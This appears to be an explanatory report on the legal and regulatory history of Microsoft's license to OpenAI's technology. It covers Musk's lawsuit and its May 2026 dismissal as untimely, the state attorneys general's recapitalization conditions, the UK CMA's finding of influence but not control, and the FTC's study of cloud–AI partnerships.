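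Scott's email asked about a different venture, more than a year before Microsoft's first license, so it is better evidence of suspicion than of knowledge. Gonzalez Rogers nevertheless found "considerable evidence" that Microsoft's knowledge might have gone beyond vague suspicion, and she left the question for trial, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

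Microsoft relied partly on its contracts, in which OpenAI assured it in 2019, 2021 and 2023 that their agreements would not breach any obligation to a third party. These assurances are limited evidence, because a company that was breaking a promise to its donors would be unlikely to tell a new investor. OpenAI's 2016 application for tax exemption also didn't mention any agreement with Musk. The nonprofit itself signed the 2019 and 2021 technology agreements, which supports the argument that it approved the license.

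In closing arguments, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy said that no testimony or document showed any restriction on Musk's donations, and that Musk had taken part in discussions about a for-profit arm. Microsoft's lawyer, Russell Cohen, argued that the dispute essentially did not concern Microsoft, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026). Nadella had testified that OpenAI kept the right to sell its own technology, which also helped the defense.

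### The verdict and the appeal

Musk sought as much as $134 billion, and by the end of the trial he was asking the court to award the money to OpenAI's nonprofit. He also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and reverse OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation.

On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors decided unanimously in less than two hours that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the case, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

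| Claim | Against | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | OpenAI, Altman and Brockman | Too late |
| Unjust enrichment | OpenAI, Altman and Brockman | Too late |
| Fraud and constructive fraud | OpenAI, Altman and Brockman | Survived in January 2026, but not among the two claims the jury decided |
| Aiding and abetting | Microsoft | The jury did not reach it |
| Interference with a contract | Microsoft | The judge rejected it in January 2026 |
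| Unjust enrichment | Microsoft | The judge rejected it as a separate claim in January 2026 but left it open as a remedy for aiding and abetting |

Musk had three years to sue and filed in August 2024, so he was too late if he had known enough by August 2021. The jury found that he was aware of OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). His public complaint about the GPT-3 license in September 2020 probably didn't help his case. He could reasonably reply that he had not known the most important fact, that nearly all the nonprofit's assets were being moved. Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Altman had told him about this.

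Reports differ on whether the jury decided the claim that Microsoft had knowingly helped OpenAI break its promises. Ars Technica reports that the jury found Microsoft not liable, while Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the jury never reached the question. Law360 is probably right, because The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals 134 billion OpenAI loss calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) reports that the verdict form has answers only to the questions about time limits.

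Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California (Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). It is unclear whether he did, and no appeal ruling is known as of early December 2026.

The dismissal did not change Microsoft's license. Musk's reported demands did not include canceling the license, but reversing the 2025 conversion could still have threatened it, because Microsoft and OpenAI signed the agreement extending the license to 2032 alongside that conversion. A court might have had to decide whether the agreement would remain valid if the conversion were reversed.

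If an appeals court revives the case, Microsoft could again have to defend itself against the aiding claim and might have to give up some of its gains. The April 2026 amendment would not protect Microsoft, because the claim concerns its earlier conduct. But the amendment weakens Musk's complaint that Microsoft had captured OpenAI, since OpenAI can now license its technology to anyone.

### The attorneys general's conditions

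State attorneys general can also enforce charitable trusts. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, reviewed the recapitalization and allowed it in October 2025 with conditions. Neither is known to have required a change to the length or scope of Microsoft's license.

The conditions affect Microsoft mainly through safety decisions. A committee of the nonprofit's board can order OpenAI to hold back a model. On safety and security questions, the directors of the for-profit company must consider only OpenAI's mission, so they cannot take into account the profits of Microsoft and other shareholders when deciding whether to release a risky model.

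The committee oversees OpenAI but not Microsoft. If it stopped OpenAI from releasing a model, Microsoft might already have a copy, and the only way to know whether Microsoft also had to withhold it would be to read the license.

### How a license could amount to control

Competition authorities can block mergers that would harm customers, but a company may be able to gain similar power over a partner without buying it. Suppose the supermarket chain in the earlier example licenses the cook's secret sauce recipe, owns the only ovens the cook may use, provides most of the cook's money, and must give permission before the cook can work with other shops. The chain may then in effect run the cook's business.

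UK merger law distinguishes between the ability to influence a company's policy, the ability to decide it, and a controlling ownership interest. A move from influence to control can count as a merger even if the company gaining control buys no more shares.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began asking for comments on Microsoft and OpenAI on 8 December 2023, 17 days after OpenAI announced Altman's return, to find out whether Microsoft's part in that return showed that Microsoft now controlled OpenAI. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) explains its decision of 5 March 2025 that Microsoft had a high degree of influence over OpenAI but did not control it.

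The CMA examined Microsoft's license, investment and supply of computing power as possible sources of control over OpenAI. It feared that Microsoft could restrict access to OpenAI's models for rivals in cloud computing and office software. The license was exclusive, except that OpenAI retained "identical rights" and some technology, including AGI, was excluded. The CMA found that the 2019 agreements made Microsoft solely responsible for commercializing the partnership's new technology, and that OpenAI gained some commercial rights only in 2021. This finding supports Nadella's claim that Microsoft allowed OpenAI to sell its own technology, but it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's sale of API access from 2020, unless Microsoft had agreed to that separately.

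The contract also gave Microsoft some consent rights. The CMA redacted most of the details from its published decision for confidentiality, but left a few examples. In early 2023, OpenAI asked Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. That collaboration did not go ahead, and the company seems to have built its product using OpenAI's API instead. When Apple wanted to put ChatGPT in its devices, Microsoft seems to have been content for OpenAI to make a deal.

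The CMA also found that OpenAI often acted independently. OpenAI raised money from new investors, looked for computing power from companies other than Microsoft, and launched ChatGPT Enterprise, which Microsoft described as aimed at Microsoft's existing customers. If Microsoft had controlled OpenAI, it would probably have stopped at least some of this.

The timing of the decision also helped Microsoft. The CMA gave particular weight to changes that reduced OpenAI's reliance on Microsoft for computing, and the companies had announced the most important of these only six weeks earlier. In 2024, the CMA might have found a stronger case that Microsoft controlled OpenAI.

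Microsoft gained influence over OpenAI in 2019, when OpenAI sold nothing in the UK and the CMA saw no reason to investigate. By the time OpenAI had become important, it was too late to review how Microsoft had gained that influence. Microsoft could therefore expand its rights in 2021 and 2023 without a full merger review, as long as its influence did not become control.

The campaign group Foxglove said the decision showed that the CMA had been "defanged", according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Britain ends probe into Microsoft's AI deal*. The group cited the British government's call for regulators to help economic growth. The CMA's published reasons do not rely on growth, and its evidence of OpenAI's independence is fairly strong. But the CMA said its decision "does not constitute a finding that no competition concerns arise".

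The case that Microsoft controls OpenAI has weakened since then. OpenAI can now license its technology to other companies and sell its models through Amazon and Google, so Microsoft has much less power to keep them from competitors. The recapitalization could strengthen the case, because it gave Microsoft ordinary shares, which normally carry votes. The CMA assessed the partnership only "in its current form", before Microsoft received those shares.

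The European Commission also concluded in 2024 that Microsoft had not gained lasting control of OpenAI, but it asked further questions about whether the companies' exclusive terms could harm competitors. The April 2026 amendment removed the last of the known exclusive terms.

### The FTC's study of access and exclusivity

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships. The agency's technology staff reported the results a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). They did not assess whether anyone had broken the law, and they hid company names in many passages, so readers often cannot tell whether a finding concerns Microsoft, Amazon or Google.

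The staff found that the partnerships gave cloud companies access to AI developers' models, source code and development methods. One cloud company described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own models were competitive. At least one had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. A company in the study called employees embedded at a partner "the primary vehicle" for transferring technology. That would fit Microsoft's right to place engineers at OpenAI, but it does not prove that the company was Microsoft or OpenAI.

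This access could give a cloud company an advantage over competitors that had to learn the same methods themselves. It could also hurt the AI developer, because the cloud company might use what it learned to build a rival product.

The staff were also concerned that exclusivity could make it hard for a developer to change cloud companies and could shut other cloud companies out of a large customer's business. Moving is slow even when a contract allows it. OpenAI's public code suggests that it was still moving to Azure 17 months after the 2019 agreement. At least one partnership also prevented the developer from releasing a new model itself before offering it on its partner's cloud.

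Two of the FTC's five commissioners objected to the staff's discussion of possible harms. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025), joined by Melissa Holyoak, called the discussion speculation and advised readers to skip it or read it "with tremendous skepticism". But he supported publishing the report and valued its account of how the partnerships work. His objection had some merit, because the staff had studied only three partnerships and had written that the effect on competition was beyond the report's scope. President Trump made Ferguson chairman of the FTC three days after he issued the statement.

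The April 2026 amendment addressed much of the concern about exclusivity, although OpenAI's products still generally ship first on Azure. It did less to address the concern about access to technology, because Microsoft keeps its access and now sells models that compete with OpenAI's.

### Other investigations and private suits

The FTC opened a broad antitrust investigation of Microsoft in November 2024 that includes its AI investments, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft OpenAI partnership raises antitrust concerns FTC says* (2025). It is unclear whether the investigation is still open.

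In Musk's lawsuit, he and his company xAI also alleged that OpenAI and Microsoft had broken antitrust law by telling investors not to fund competitors. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported that Gonzalez Rogers refused to issue an early order against them and noted that xAI had offered news articles as evidence. Ending the license's exclusivity does not address this allegation, because it concerned competitors' access to money, not to OpenAI's technology. The judge had split the lawsuit into two phases, and the May 2026 verdict covered only claims from the first. The status of the second phase is unclear.

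In October 2025, a group of ChatGPT subscribers filed a proposed class action against Microsoft in San Francisco, Reuters reported. They argued that Microsoft's exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing had limited supply and kept ChatGPT's prices high. The complaint was not about the license. Microsoft had already loosened its exclusive right in January 2025. It gave up its right of first refusal later in October 2025 and Azure's exclusivity over the API in April 2026, but these changes would not defeat a claim that customers had overpaid in earlier years.
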